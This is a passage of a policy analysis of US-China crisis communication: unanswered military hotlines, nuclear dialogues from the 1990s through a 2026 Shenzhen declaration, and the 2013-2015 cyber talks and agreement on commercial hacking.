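Beijing may also fear that a reliable line would make American forces bolder. Michael Green, a former White House official for Asia, told The Christian Science Monitor that the Chinese "want us to be anxious and nervous" and don't want to make patrols over the South China Sea easier. After the balloon crisis, unnamed Chinese sources said that Washington uses hotlines to make increasingly brazen behaviour seem normal. Beijing objects to safety rules at sea for the same reason. Some Americans, in turn, worry that China could use crisis lines to deceive them, according to The Washington Times.

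China's agreements with other countries count somewhat against this explanation. On 31 March 2023, less than two months after refusing Austin's call, it opened a defence hotline with Japan, an American ally whose forces it meets at sea. The two ministers first used it on 16 May for a 20-minute conversation, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *First telephone call of the Hotline Between Japan-China Defense Authorities* (2023). So Beijing does not reject all military hotlines. But a government that wants its rival to stay nervous can sign an agreement and still decline to answer, and a planned first call between ministers is weak evidence of what would happen after a collision.

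Beijing's fear of bolder American operations also doesn't fit the balloon incident well, because the surveillance in that case was Chinese. That fear is probably a better explanation for why Beijing has done little to make the lines dependable than for any single missed call. Lack of authority explains most of the delay in 2001, and deliberate refusal explains most of what happened in 2023.

The Chinese participants at Blair's seminar presented a new crisis management system, so the first hours of a crisis might go better than they did in 2001. Moriarty worries more about decisions at the top. A group of leaders made them in 2001, and he doubts that anyone today would tell Xi Jinping an unpleasant truth. Wilder says Chinese contacts still tell him that their system does not allow its leader to take such calls.

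### The Moscow-Washington link

US officials probably expect quick replies on crisis lines because of the Cold War. War on the Rocks suggests that the hotline with the Soviet Union taught them to assume that a message on such a line is urgent.

Washington and Moscow opened that link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when important messages had taken hours to arrive. It was a teleprinter circuit, despite the popular image of a red telephone. Operators at both ends staffed it day and night and exchanged test messages every hour. Leaders sent text in their own language, so the other side could translate and discuss it before replying.

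The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was the first to use the Moscow-Washington hotline in a crisis, on the opening day of the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Three days later Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and US carriers launched aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin why the planes were in the air, so that Moscow would not think the United States was joining the war. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev defended the invasion, and Carter rejected his explanation.

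The technology of the US-Soviet hotline would be easy to copy, but the political conditions would be harder to reproduce. The United States and the Soviet Union had just come close to nuclear war and both wanted the line, whereas it was Washington that asked China for a military hotline. The Soviet link was also meant for the leaders themselves. Staff at the American terminal in the Pentagon relayed messages to the White House without waiting for a department to approve the contact.

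### What better design could change

Four features of the US-Soviet link, or of similar proposals, could help with missed calls, but how much they would help depends on why Beijing doesn't answer.

| Feature | If officials lack authority | If silence is a signal | If Beijing fears bolder US operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named duty officers | Somebody is there on a Sunday | No effect | No effect |
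| Written messages | Leaders can study the exact words before they reply | The information arrives even if the minister refuses to talk | Little effect |
| Routine test calls | Staff get used to answering | Little effect | May add to the objection, because the line becomes more reliable |
| Duty to acknowledge | A junior officer can confirm receipt without asking permission | Confirming receipt is easier to separate from agreeing to talk | May add to the objection |

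Written messages look the most useful, because they help whether calls go unanswered for lack of authority or by deliberate refusal. In 2023 Austin could not explain anything by telephone unless Wei agreed to talk. A text on a monitored line would have delivered the explanation anyway. If Beijing also had a duty to acknowledge messages, Washington would know that the text had arrived. Acknowledgment matters most when the sender is reporting an accident, as the planned AI incident channel is meant to do.

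Beijing would have to agree to these features first. If it values American uncertainty, it would want something in return for giving that up, most obviously fewer surveillance flights. By Blair's account, Washington suspended the flights for a couple of months after the 2001 collision, then resumed them with fighters nearby.

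## Nuclear talks from the 1990s to 2026

A missed call after a collision at sea is more dangerous because both countries have nuclear weapons. American and Chinese weapons scientists, retired officers and diplomats have met since the 1990s to discuss those weapons. In November 2026 the two presidents promised further talks that would also include Russia.

### Secrecy, openness and no first use

China has about 600 nuclear warheads and may have 1,000 by 2030, according to estimates repeated in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin*. The Federation of American Scientists put the US military stockpile at about 3,700 in 2025.

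This gap explains much of what each government wants from talks. China says its nuclear weapons are for retaliation, so enough of them must survive an American attack to strike back. A small force survives partly because the attacker does not know how many missiles there are or where they are. If both countries published their numbers and locations, China would lose more protection than the United States, which has thousands of warheads, many of them on submarines.

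American officials see China's secrecy about its nuclear forces as a danger in itself. Santoro and Gromoll (2020), two long-time American participants in the unofficial talks, write in their review *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* that gaps in knowledge about those forces encouraged US policymakers to think about worst cases. Washington therefore wants China to be more open, and wants practical steps against accidents and misreadings to come first.

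Beijing would rather begin with political promises. It has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first and wants the United States to do the same. It also wants Washington to accept "mutual vulnerability", meaning that each country acknowledges the other could destroy it in retaliation and does not try to change this. Senior Americans in the unofficial talks conceded that mutual vulnerability was already a fact, but said no president could admit it to Congress or to allies such as Japan that rely on American nuclear protection.

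Another American argument against a no-first-use pledge is that Japan and South Korea might doubt that the United States would defend them, and might then build their own nuclear weapons. Nobody can verify a pledge, so American participants gave little weight to China's own. Santoro and Gromoll add that the Chinese position is muddled, because if China trusted an American pledge, it would need no force for retaliation. That goes too far, since China could value a pledge that changed American war plans and still keep its missiles as insurance. Santoro and Gromoll also suspect that Beijing really wants to weaken US alliances, but another motive they mention is enough to explain the demand. A pledge would rule out American nuclear use against Chinese conventional forces in a war over Taiwan.

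Missile defence makes the disagreement worse. An American attack might destroy most of China's missiles, and defences could then stop the few that China managed to launch. American participants in the unofficial talks said the systems in Asia were aimed at North Korea and could not stop China's long-range force. A Chinese officer replied, "We are not idiots". In May 2025 China and Russia jointly criticised President Trump's planned Golden Dome missile shield, as Liu reported in *China and Russia accuse US of raising risk of nuclear war*. They did so again a year later, according to The News' *Russia, China in warning over return to 'law of the jungle'*.

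### The weapons laboratories, 1994 to 1998

American and Chinese weapons scientists were in touch long before officials were. In 1978, Chinese physicists toured Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. Americans later visited Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Hecker (2026), who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, gives an inside account of these contacts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. On an early visit, Chinese specialists asked a former director of the laboratory for help with permissive action links, electronic codes that prevent anyone from setting off a weapon without authority. Officials in Washington refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Three of the five Americans who toured Lop Nur and other weapons sites in 1990 had ties to American intelligence analysis.

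Hecker first went to China in March 1994. The Soviet collapse had left nuclear material in Russia poorly protected, and he wanted to know whether China had a similar problem. At a civilian institute in Beijing, he found safety and security practices "lax or non-existent".

That July the State Department asked the Department of Energy, which oversees the American weapons laboratories, to set up exchanges between the laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. The main partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. Its scientists wanted to work on basic physics, computing and weapons safety. The American government worried about espionage and possible Chinese help to Pakistan and North Korea, so it limited the programme at first to arms control, nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material. Prindle, who managed the China programmes at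 Sandia, one of the American weapons laboratories, reports in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998) that six American agencies supervised the contacts and that no money went to China.

The largest project was a week-long demonstration, held in Beijing in June 1998, of how to protect and account for nuclear material. The two sides set up a vault-like room containing real nuclear material at the China Institute of Atomic Energy. The Chinese supplied instruments that measure such material without damaging it, and the Americans supplied intrusion sensors, a display for entries and alarms, and accounting software. Such a system lets a guard see who has entered and an inspector check whether anything is missing.

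The scientists also held a workshop on export controls in August 1997, the same week China issued new rules on nuclear exports. Eighteen people traveled 28 hours from the weapons academy's base in Sichuan to attend. The workshop came too late to shape the rules, but people who understood the technology learned there how to help enforce them.

Some requests risked exposing secrets. The Americans proposed that both countries record the ground tremors from mining explosions, so that monitors of the nuclear test ban would not mistake one for a bomb. The Chinese institute that had conducted the country's nuclear tests declined because it feared the data might help outsiders work out how powerful those tests had been. The Chinese remained cautious despite good personal relations. In October 1994, the weapons academy carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur without Hecker's knowledge while it was hosting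 him in Sichuan.

### The Cox Report

In June 1998 the House of Representatives created a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had improperly passed missile technology to China. The committee later extended its inquiry to American nuclear weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese man had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information on the W-88, a modern American submarine warhead. The committee concluded that Chinese spies had targeted the laboratories and "almost certainly" still had sources there. Its five Republicans and four Democrats adopted the report unanimously on 30 December, according to the Congressional Research Service.

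The New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos on 6 March 1999, and within days the government fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged him with spying. He spent months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. The newspaper later admitted shortcomings in its coverage.

In April 1999, a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah confirmed for the Director of Central Intelligence that China had obtained secret warhead information by espionage. The panel judged that the information had probably helped China develop weapons faster, and that China had more likely used it to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. But it urged the government to assess the value of contacts between the laboratories, including for nuclear safety.

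It is much less clear that the secrets got out through the exchanges. The walk-in came forward in 1995, two years before the joint projects began, though scientists had been visiting each other since the 1970s. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a reply from the American laboratory side, says that elaborate controls governed the meetings from the start. People who ran or defended the laboratories had reason to play down the risk, but Hecker writes that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos in the nearly 30 years since.

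American and Chinese participants differ on how the exchanges ended. Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general, writes in Roberts's *Taking Stock* (2020) that the American side halted them in 1998. Hecker recalls that American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged contact and that the Chinese government then ended all contact with the laboratories for several years. Both blame the Cox Report, so the exchanges probably ended in early 1999.

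In January 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the weapons academy, told Hecker that he wanted to resume cooperation. But the general in charge of China's weapons programme insisted on a letter from Washington saying that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, could get colleagues to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". Hu explained that the Cox Report had circulated widely in China, where people came to believe that their celebrated weapons scientists had merely stolen American designs. The general wanted the letter to clear the scientists' names.

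Cooperation therefore continued mostly with civilian institutes. A second demonstration followed in 2005, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics the two countries improved the protection of radioactive material at 11 facilities. In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang argued for resuming the laboratory exchanges, beginning with less sensitive work, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). By then the exchanges had improved how China's civilian nuclear sector guarded and counted its material. Hecker does not know how much of this reached the military side, where the Americans had lost their contacts.

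### What the unofficial talks taught, 2004 to 2019

The Track 1.5 nuclear dialogue was much broader than the laboratory programme. Roberts counts 22 meetings, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii, which cost the Pentagon about $5 million, or roughly $230,000 each. The first Beijing session, in 2004, had 29 participants. Later ones had about 80, including active officers from the force that operates China's nuclear missiles.

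Participants needed four or five years to agree on what basic words meant. When Americans spoke of strengthening "deterrence", their Chinese counterparts heard a threat of blackmail. Americans used "strategic stability" to mean a balance in which neither side has reason to use nuclear weapons first or start an arms race. To the Chinese, it concerned the whole relationship, including whether Washington would accept a stronger China, and they suspected that Americans used the phrase as polite cover for keeping China down.

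Once people knew each other, members of the Chinese delegation began to disagree in front of the Americans. They revealed that Beijing had debated whether to keep its no-first-use policy if American conventional missiles were destroying its nuclear forces. They said the policy had survived, but some participants doubted that it could hold in such a war. Some also asked whether the pledge covered Taiwan, since Beijing considers the island part of China. An American planner could learn from this that a conventional attack on certain Chinese bases might bring a nuclear response despite the official policy.

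The Chinese participants also warned that a nuclear war with China could not stay limited, because China would fire its missiles at American cities if it thought it was about to lose them. For years they resisted discussing how to manage a nuclear crisis, and at first they kept the subject off the agenda. They became more willing to discuss it when exercises used invented countries, or India and Pakistan, in place of the United States and China.

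China learned mainly about American policy. US participants explained each Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy, and answered detailed questions about a missile-defence radar planned for South Korea, on which the Chinese government had declined an official briefing. Most of what the Americans shared was already public, so Santoro and Gromoll conclude that China received more information but the United States learned things it could not easily have found elsewhere. Yao also called the meetings a valuable learning experience.

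The Americans heard in these talks why China's arsenal might grow, but not how quickly or by how much. Chinese participants insisted that their country would not seek to match the American arsenal, but they also warned repeatedly that American missile defences and conventional weapons could lead China to build a larger force. In June 2021, the Washington Post reported that China was building more than 100 new missile silos in its western desert (Santoro, 2022, *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*). The new silos were consistent with those warnings, and China is still far from matching the United States.

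### Why the Americans stopped paying

The sponsors had wanted the unofficial talks to lead to official ones. In 2006 President Bush proposed to Hu Jintao that the commander of China's nuclear missile force visit his American counterpart. The two defence ministries held a seminar for experts at the Pentagon in April 2008. Later that year Beijing postponed the follow-up in protest at an arms sale to Taiwan, and the ministries never held another seminar.

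After Barack Obama and Xi Jinping met in California in 2013, many Chinese participants said they would recommend official talks. In 2015, Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro subtitled *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations* "Time to Move to Track-1 Dialogue". Beijing still said conditions were not ripe. It expected pressure to disclose more about its forces and did not want nuclear weapons to dominate the relationship as they had dominated relations between Washington and Moscow.

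Beijing also began to argue that official talks were unnecessary because the unofficial ones worked so well. The money American sponsors spent to bring about official talks was therefore giving Beijing a reason to refuse them. The sponsors tried withholding information. Washington offered to brief China on the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review only through official channels, and Beijing declined, presumably because it could learn most of the contents elsewhere.

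The Chinese side then failed to hold the Beijing meeting in 2018. No officers from the missile force attended the Hawaii session in May 2019, possibly because of US sanctions or visa problems. The sponsors gave Beijing until March 2020 to reschedule its next meeting. When it did not, they ended their support.

The decision is understandable but achieved little. Official consultations did not begin for another three and a half years, and nothing suggests that losing the unofficial talks persuaded Beijing to agree to official ones. In the meantime, the United States had fewer chances to question Chinese officers, just as news of the silos broke. Wheeler (2014), in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, had advised the government to keep such meetings going without expecting too much of them. That looks like the better judgement, given how little they cost. Some private contacts survived,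 including a dialogue between Chinese scientists and the US National Academies that began in 1988 and was still running when Yao wrote in 2020.

### One official round, November 2023

On 6 November 2023, nine days before Joe Biden and Xi met in California, Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, held talks in Washington with Sun Xiaobo, the head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department. Stewart asked for more openness about China's nuclear forces and for practical ways to reduce risks. Sun could not order such steps himself, because his department handles diplomacy and does not command any missiles.

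American officials said the following spring that Beijing had not given a substantive answer to their proposals. On 17 July 2024 China's Foreign Ministry announced it was holding off on a second round. It said American arms sales to Taiwan had damaged the political atmosphere for arms control talks. The State Department accused Beijing of following Russia, which had also refused to discuss arms control while other disputes continued.

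Beijing's grievance over Taiwan only partly explains why it suspended these talks. The maritime safety meetings had resumed in April 2024 and continued after July, although Beijing was just as angry about American arms sales. The nuclear talks were easier for Beijing to give up because Washington wanted them more and Beijing expected them to consist largely of questions about its arsenal. The consultation produced no agreed text or new practice, and its only known result was one exchange of views.

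### Notice of a missile test

On 25 September 2024, two months after suspending the talks, China launched an intercontinental missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. It had not tested such a missile over the open ocean since 1980. The Pentagon said it had received some advance notice, called this a good thing, and asked for a regular notification arrangement.

Launch notification is one of the simplest confidence-building measures. Before a missile test, a government tells the other side roughly when and where the missile will take off and where it should land. When American satellites detect the heat of a launch, officers can compare it with the notice instead of guessing whether an attack has begun.

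The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. China and Russia have had their own notification agreement since 2009. The United States and China have no such agreement, because their 2014 memorandum on military activities left out missile launches.

The Chinese notice in 2024 shows that Beijing can warn Washington of a launch without giving away important secrets. But China had to issue some warning anyway, because a missile that comes down in the Pacific endangers ships and aircraft. It fires most of its test missiles within its own territory, where it has no such need, and under a standing agreement American intelligence would also learn when to watch. The 2024 notice therefore does not establish a regular practice, although China gave it while nuclear talks were suspended and when it had nothing obvious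 to gain from pleasing Washington.

### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump returned to office in January 2025 wanting arms control talks with both China and Russia. That October, shortly before he met Xi, he ordered the United States to resume nuclear weapons testing. He pushed to make arms control central to the three-way meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to The Asian Age's *Trump, Xi, Putin Agree on 'Peace Declaration'*.

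The meeting of Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin lasted about 90 minutes, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Xinhua published the full text of their declaration as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The first three of its four short points concern reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the presidents reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and say their countries will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

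Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used the sentence about nuclear war in 1985. China and the United States had already endorsed it, together with Russia, Britain and France, in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022). The 2022 statement went further by also saying that nuclear weapons should serve only to defend, deter and prevent war.

The promise of a three-way dialogue is more significant. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit (2026)* notes that China had long refused formal nuclear talks with the United States and Russia on the grounds that its arsenal was much smaller. Chinese participants in the unofficial talks had suspected a hidden agenda in American efforts to bring China into disarmament negotiations with Russia. In Shenzhen, China agreed to a three-way dialogue on risks and proliferation,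 but the text does not mention the size of any country's arsenal. The agreement is closer to what Washington has asked for than to a no-first-use pledge, although the text does not mention transparency either.

The declaration does not specify when the first meeting will be held or who will attend. Putin conceded that the goals were not ambitious and that nobody would have to comply. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association in Washington, welcomed the sentence about nuclear war but said, "We need much more than rhetoric". Xi called for regular high-level meetings and early consultation on sensitive issues, according to Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit*. If officials set a schedule for these meetings, the dialogue will already have lasted longer than the 2023 consultation.

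### What remains open

In July 2024 China proposed that the five recognised nuclear powers negotiate a treaty on no first use of nuclear weapons, and that proposal remains open. The United States is unlikely to accept while its allies depend on the possibility of American nuclear use. Agreement on limits to missile defence looks no more likely. In talks that included Russia, both Russia and China would probably object to Golden Dome, the American missile defence programme.

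Washington could acknowledge mutual vulnerability more easily, since it would not have to remove any weapons. Chinese participants had seemed partly satisfied when Americans spoke of "strategic stability" with China, which they took as a tacit admission. But the first Trump administration dropped that phrase, and a president who promises to shield the country from missiles would find it harder to make the admission than his predecessors did.

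At a 2014 session of the unofficial talks, held in Hawaii, participants considered reciprocal visits to nuclear test sites and mutual notification of tests of missile defences and long-range conventional weapons. This notification would cover the American systems that worry China most, so it might be a fairer exchange than notification of nuclear missile tests alone. American scientists had visited Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, by 1990, but when Chinese weapons scientists asked to see the Nevada test site in 1994, the Department of Energy refused.

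Launch notification has the best chance of agreement. Russia already has notification agreements with both the United States and China, so officials have two existing texts to copy from, and China gave notice of a launch in 2024 without any agreement. The presidents have also declared that the new dialogue will be about risk reduction. Beijing could still ask for something in return, as some Chinese officers did when they sought notice of US arms sales to Taiwan. Those sales stopped official nuclear talks in 2008 and 2024, and the declaration does nothing to protect the new dialogue from another suspension.

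## Cyber talks and the 2015 agreement on commercial theft

American negotiators got few commitments from Beijing in the nuclear talks but did better on hacking. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would steal business secrets over computer networks to help its own companies. Break-ins by Chinese groups at American companies fell sharply around that time, but the decline began more than a year before the promise, while the official cyber talks were suspended. Supporters of talks with Beijing nonetheless often cite the agreement as a success.

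### The working group of 2013

Governments routinely spy on each other's officials and armed forces, and the United States did not want to stop doing so. Its narrower complaint, according to China Business Review's *The first US-China cybersecurity working group meets next week*, was that Chinese state hackers also took non-military secrets from companies, which helped China's economy at American expense. In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant traced years of such theft to the PLA's Unit 61398. China called the accusation unfounded.

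Secretary of State John Kerry announced a joint working group on cybersecurity during a visit to China in April 2013, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Meet on Cybersecurity* (2013). The group, which included military and civilian officials from both countries, first met in Washington on 8 July. Christopher Painter, the US coordinator for cyber issues, and Dai Bing of the Chinese Foreign Ministry led it, according to the BBC's *US-China cyber security working group meets*. The two sides discussed commercial theft and how states should behave in cyberspace, and agreed to meet again by the end of the year.

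A few weeks earlier, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, had begun to disclose how widely the United States spied on foreign networks. *Redline Drawn*, a 2016 study by FireEye, the security company that had bought Mandiant, argues that the disclosures drew public attention away from Chinese theft and weakened Washington's bargaining position.

Some signs were encouraging. James Lewis, a former US official, told Congress in July that in private, Chinese officials had stopped denying the theft. The month before, in a UN group of experts, China had accepted that existing international law applies to cyberspace, a position it had previously opposed. But Dai's ministry had no authority over the PLA, so he could not have stopped Unit 61398 even if he had wanted to.

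### The indictments of May 2014

On 19 May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers from Unit 61398 with hacking five companies and a trade union over eight years. These were the first such charges they had brought against people working for a foreign state. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* shows what Washington meant by commercial theft.

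According to the indictment, one officer stole pipe designs from Westinghouse while the company was building four nuclear power plants in China and negotiating with a Chinese state-owned firm. Another took thousands of files from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld, including files on its cash flow and its lawyers' advice in a trade dispute. Around the same time, the US Commerce Department found that Chinese solar companies were selling in America below fair value. Unit 61398 also assigned an officer to do programming work for a state-owned firm, including building a secret database about the iron and steel industries.

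Prosecutors had little chance of bringing the officers to court. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of PLA officers* (2014) describes the charges as part of a wider American effort to establish an international norm against spying for commercial gain.

Beijing suspended the working group the same day. In *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), the spokesman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the United States lacked sincerity about solving cyber problems through dialogue. He denied that the Chinese military had ever stolen trade secrets and accused American agencies of breaking into the networks of Chinese government departments, companies and universities. Most of Beijing's suspensions of talks have been over other issues, but this one was over hacking, which the talks were about.

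The suspension also affected private contacts. *Suspension of cyber group will affect Sino-US talks* (Cao, 2014) quoted a Chinese specialist who thought it a bad time for cybersecurity institutes to hold conferences. Kerry went to Beijing in July 2014 but failed to revive the group. State Councillor Yang Jiechi told reporters that Washington should first "create conditions" for dialogue (*No thawing of cyber tensions on Kerry's Beijing trip*, FCW, 2014). A year later, the two governments' main annual meeting produced 127 listed outcomes but no agreement on cyberspace (*Was There Progress on Cyber at the U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue?*, Segal, 2015).

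### September 2015

In April 2015 Obama signed an executive order that let him sanction people and organisations involved in serious hacking. In June American officials blamed China for hacking the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees. By the US government's own definition this was ordinary espionage, but it added to the pressure for a response.

The White House used Xi's state visit to Washington, due in late September, to press Beijing on commercial theft, according to *Xi's First State Visit to US* (Glaser and Vitello 2016). National Security Adviser Susan Rice travelled to Beijing in late August and apparently warned that continued theft would spoil the visit. On 30 August the Washington Post reported that the administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals that had profited from stolen secrets. Glaser and Vitello believe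 the leak was meant to force Beijing to act before Xi arrived.

Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, a Politburo member who headed the Party's commission for law enforcement and the courts, to Washington as a special envoy. Meng arrived on 9 September and met Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson, Kerry, Rice and FBI Director James Comey. The talks on Friday 11 September went on all night, and an unnamed official told the Washington Post that the two sides had reached "substantial agreement". The administration then put off the sanctions to avoid overshadowing Xi's visit, according to Fortune (2015). Chinese state media reported an "important consensus" on fighting cybercrime (China Daily, 2015).

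Meng's position probably helped because, unlike Dai, he could speak for Xi and for the Party's domestic security apparatus. It probably also helped that Johnson and Comey were there, since they ran the agencies that would handle cybercrime cases.

The next two weeks consisted mostly of public gestures. On 15 September, China's Foreign Ministry said it would hold accountable anyone who carried out cyber espionage from Chinese territory. Around the same time, Chinese authorities arrested a handful of hackers and said they were connected to the break-in at the personnel office. On the 16th, Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. Rice repeated the warning in a speech on the 21st.

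Xi landed in Seattle on the 22nd. In an interview published that day, he said that the Chinese government did not steal commercial secrets or encourage Chinese companies to do so. He dined with Obama in Washington on the 24th, and they announced the agreement on the 25th. Obama said he was still ready to impose sanctions on hackers who persisted (Spetalnick and Martina, 2015, *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*).

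### What the two governments promised

The White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) have almost identical passages on hacking. According to both, neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information, to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage.

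| Conduct | Position in the 2015 texts |
|---|---|
| State hacking to pass business secrets to companies | Both governments promise not to do it or knowingly support it |
| Hacking for political or military intelligence | Not mentioned |
| Gaining access to infrastructure in order to sabotage it in a war | Not mentioned |
| Stealing business secrets through recruited insiders | Outside the cyber promise, but China's list says that states "should not" do it |
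| Requests for help with a cybercrime investigation | Timely responses and cooperation, within each country's laws |

A government accused of breaking the promise can say, for example, that it did not know what a contractor was doing, or that it wanted the information for military reasons. FireEye repeatedly found cases where the second defence was possible, such as when intruders showed interest in navigation software that both an air force and an aircraft manufacturer could use. Outsiders cannot tell which use Beijing had in mind without seeing where the data went.

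Glaser and Vitello also report a promise not to target each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime, but neither official text contains one. Both texts welcome a July 2015 report by UN experts that includes a voluntary norm against damaging critical infrastructure, which may explain the claim. That norm does not clearly prohibit a government from breaking into a foreign power grid and keeping the access for later use.

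Beijing could accept the promise easily, because Xi had always denied that his government engaged in commercial theft and did not have to confess to anything. His real concession was to accept the American distinction between spying for security and spying for profit. China's Foreign Ministry had treated the two as the same offence in 2014, when it answered a charge of commercial theft by complaining about American surveillance of foreign leaders. Some Chinese analysts criticised Xi in private for accepting the distinction.

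The agreement had no inspections and no agreed penalty. Even so, G20 leaders endorsed similar language at their summit in Turkey that November, although they used the weaker word "should".

### The ministerial dialogue and its hotline

The presidents also set up a twice-yearly dialogue on cybercrime. The US attorney general and the secretary of homeland security led the American side, and a minister led the Chinese side. Participants included the FBI and American intelligence agencies, and China's Ministry of Public Security and Ministry of State Security. These agencies investigate hacking, and some also employ hackers, so their officials could find out what had happened in a given case and perhaps stop it.

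Most of the work was meant to be routine. When one country traced an attack to a computer in the other, it would ask for information or help in stopping the attack. At each meeting, ministers would review how quickly and how well the other side had answered. If a request stalled, officials could raise it over a hotline. The hotline was therefore a way to follow up on police cooperation and was not designed for a crisis like the balloon shootdown.

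State Councillor Guo Shengkun, Attorney General Loretta Lynch and Johnson led the first round in Washington on 1 and 2 December 2015. They agreed on guidelines for requests, procedures for the hotline and a joint exercise for the following spring. Xinhua reported that they also discussed the break-in at the personnel office, and that an investigation had found it to be an ordinary crime with no state behind it. The United States did not comment. If American officials were right that the Chinese state was responsible, Beijing was using the new cooperation on cybercrime to clear itself.

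Two more rounds followed in 2016. In 2017 the first Trump administration replaced the dialogue with a broader one on law enforcement and cybersecurity.

### Did the hacking stop?

American officials disagreed at first about whether China had changed its behaviour. In November 2015 the government's counterintelligence chief, Bill Evanina, said he had seen "no indication" that it had. Unnamed officials told the Washington Post that the Chinese military had scaled back its theft of commercial secrets.

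FireEye published the most detailed evidence in June 2016. Its analysts reviewed 72 groups that they suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests, using records from early 2013 onwards. The data came from FireEye's investigations for clients and its monitoring of their networks. The analysts found 262 cases in which a group had entered a victim's network from outside, 182 in the United States and 80 elsewhere.

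The number of active compromises began to fall in mid-2014. The decline was already well under way when the number dropped again shortly before Xi's visit, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90 per cent over two years and attributed the figure to FireEye's report, although the report's text gives no percentage.

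The intrusions continued after the agreement. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups enter the networks of companies in the United States, Europe and Japan, including semiconductor makers and an American aerospace firm. FireEye did not see business data leave a network in the cases it describes from that period, but in at least two of them the intruders had gathered files as if to remove them.

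These numbers show a real change in what FireEye could see, but they are a poor measure of whether China kept the promise. FireEye counted intrusions of every kind, and the promise covered only those meant to help companies. Laura Galante, FireEye's director of threat intelligence, told Fortune (2016) that it was hard to know whether the intruders worked for the state and whether their motives were economic. The data also came from FireEye's customers, who were not a random sample of American companies.

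FireEye, at least, had no commercial reason to exaggerate the decline, because it earned money by cleaning up after intrusions. In August 2016 it was cutting jobs, and it lowered its 2016 revenue forecast from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, according to the International Business Times' *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* (2016).

The improvement did not last. In 2018 US officials accused China of renewed commercial hacking. The Trump administration was then using Chinese theft of technology to justify tariffs, so it had a motive to make the accusation. But FireEye's figures end in May 2016, so the figures and the accusation can both be right if the hacking fell for two or three years and then picked up.

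Theft by other means had continued throughout. In October 2018 the United States extradited Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, from Belgium to stand trial. According to Fortune (2018), he had been trying since at least December 2013 to recruit experts from companies such as GE Aviation by inviting them to China, supposedly to give a university talk. John Demers, the Justice Department's head of national security, called the case part of a policy of "developing China at American expense". Xu's ministry took part in the cybercrime dialogue, but his recruiting did not breach the main promise of 2015 because recruiting an engineer is not hacking.

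### Why it fell

The threat of sanctions explains the agreement well, since Beijing had refused cyber talks for more than a year and then sent a Politburo member to Washington within two weeks of the leak. But the threat cannot have started the decline, which began in mid-2014, before the executive order existed. The indictments fit that date better. If they caused the decline, they did more against commercial theft than the working group they ended. FireEye thinks that public exposure by security companies also contributed.

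Xi's changes to the military are another plausible cause. Soon after taking power, he began a campaign against corruption that went after officials who used state resources for their own purposes. An army unit that did private work for a steel company, as the American indictment alleged, would have been an obvious target. He also brought cyber operations under tighter central control. However, the largest reorganisation, which created a new force for space and cyber operations, came at the end of 2015, after most of the decline. FireEye also found no coordinated change across the groups. One kept using the same tools against chemical companies from 2014 to 2016, while another stopped attacking American victims altogether. A single order from the top would probably have changed the groups' behaviour more uniformly.

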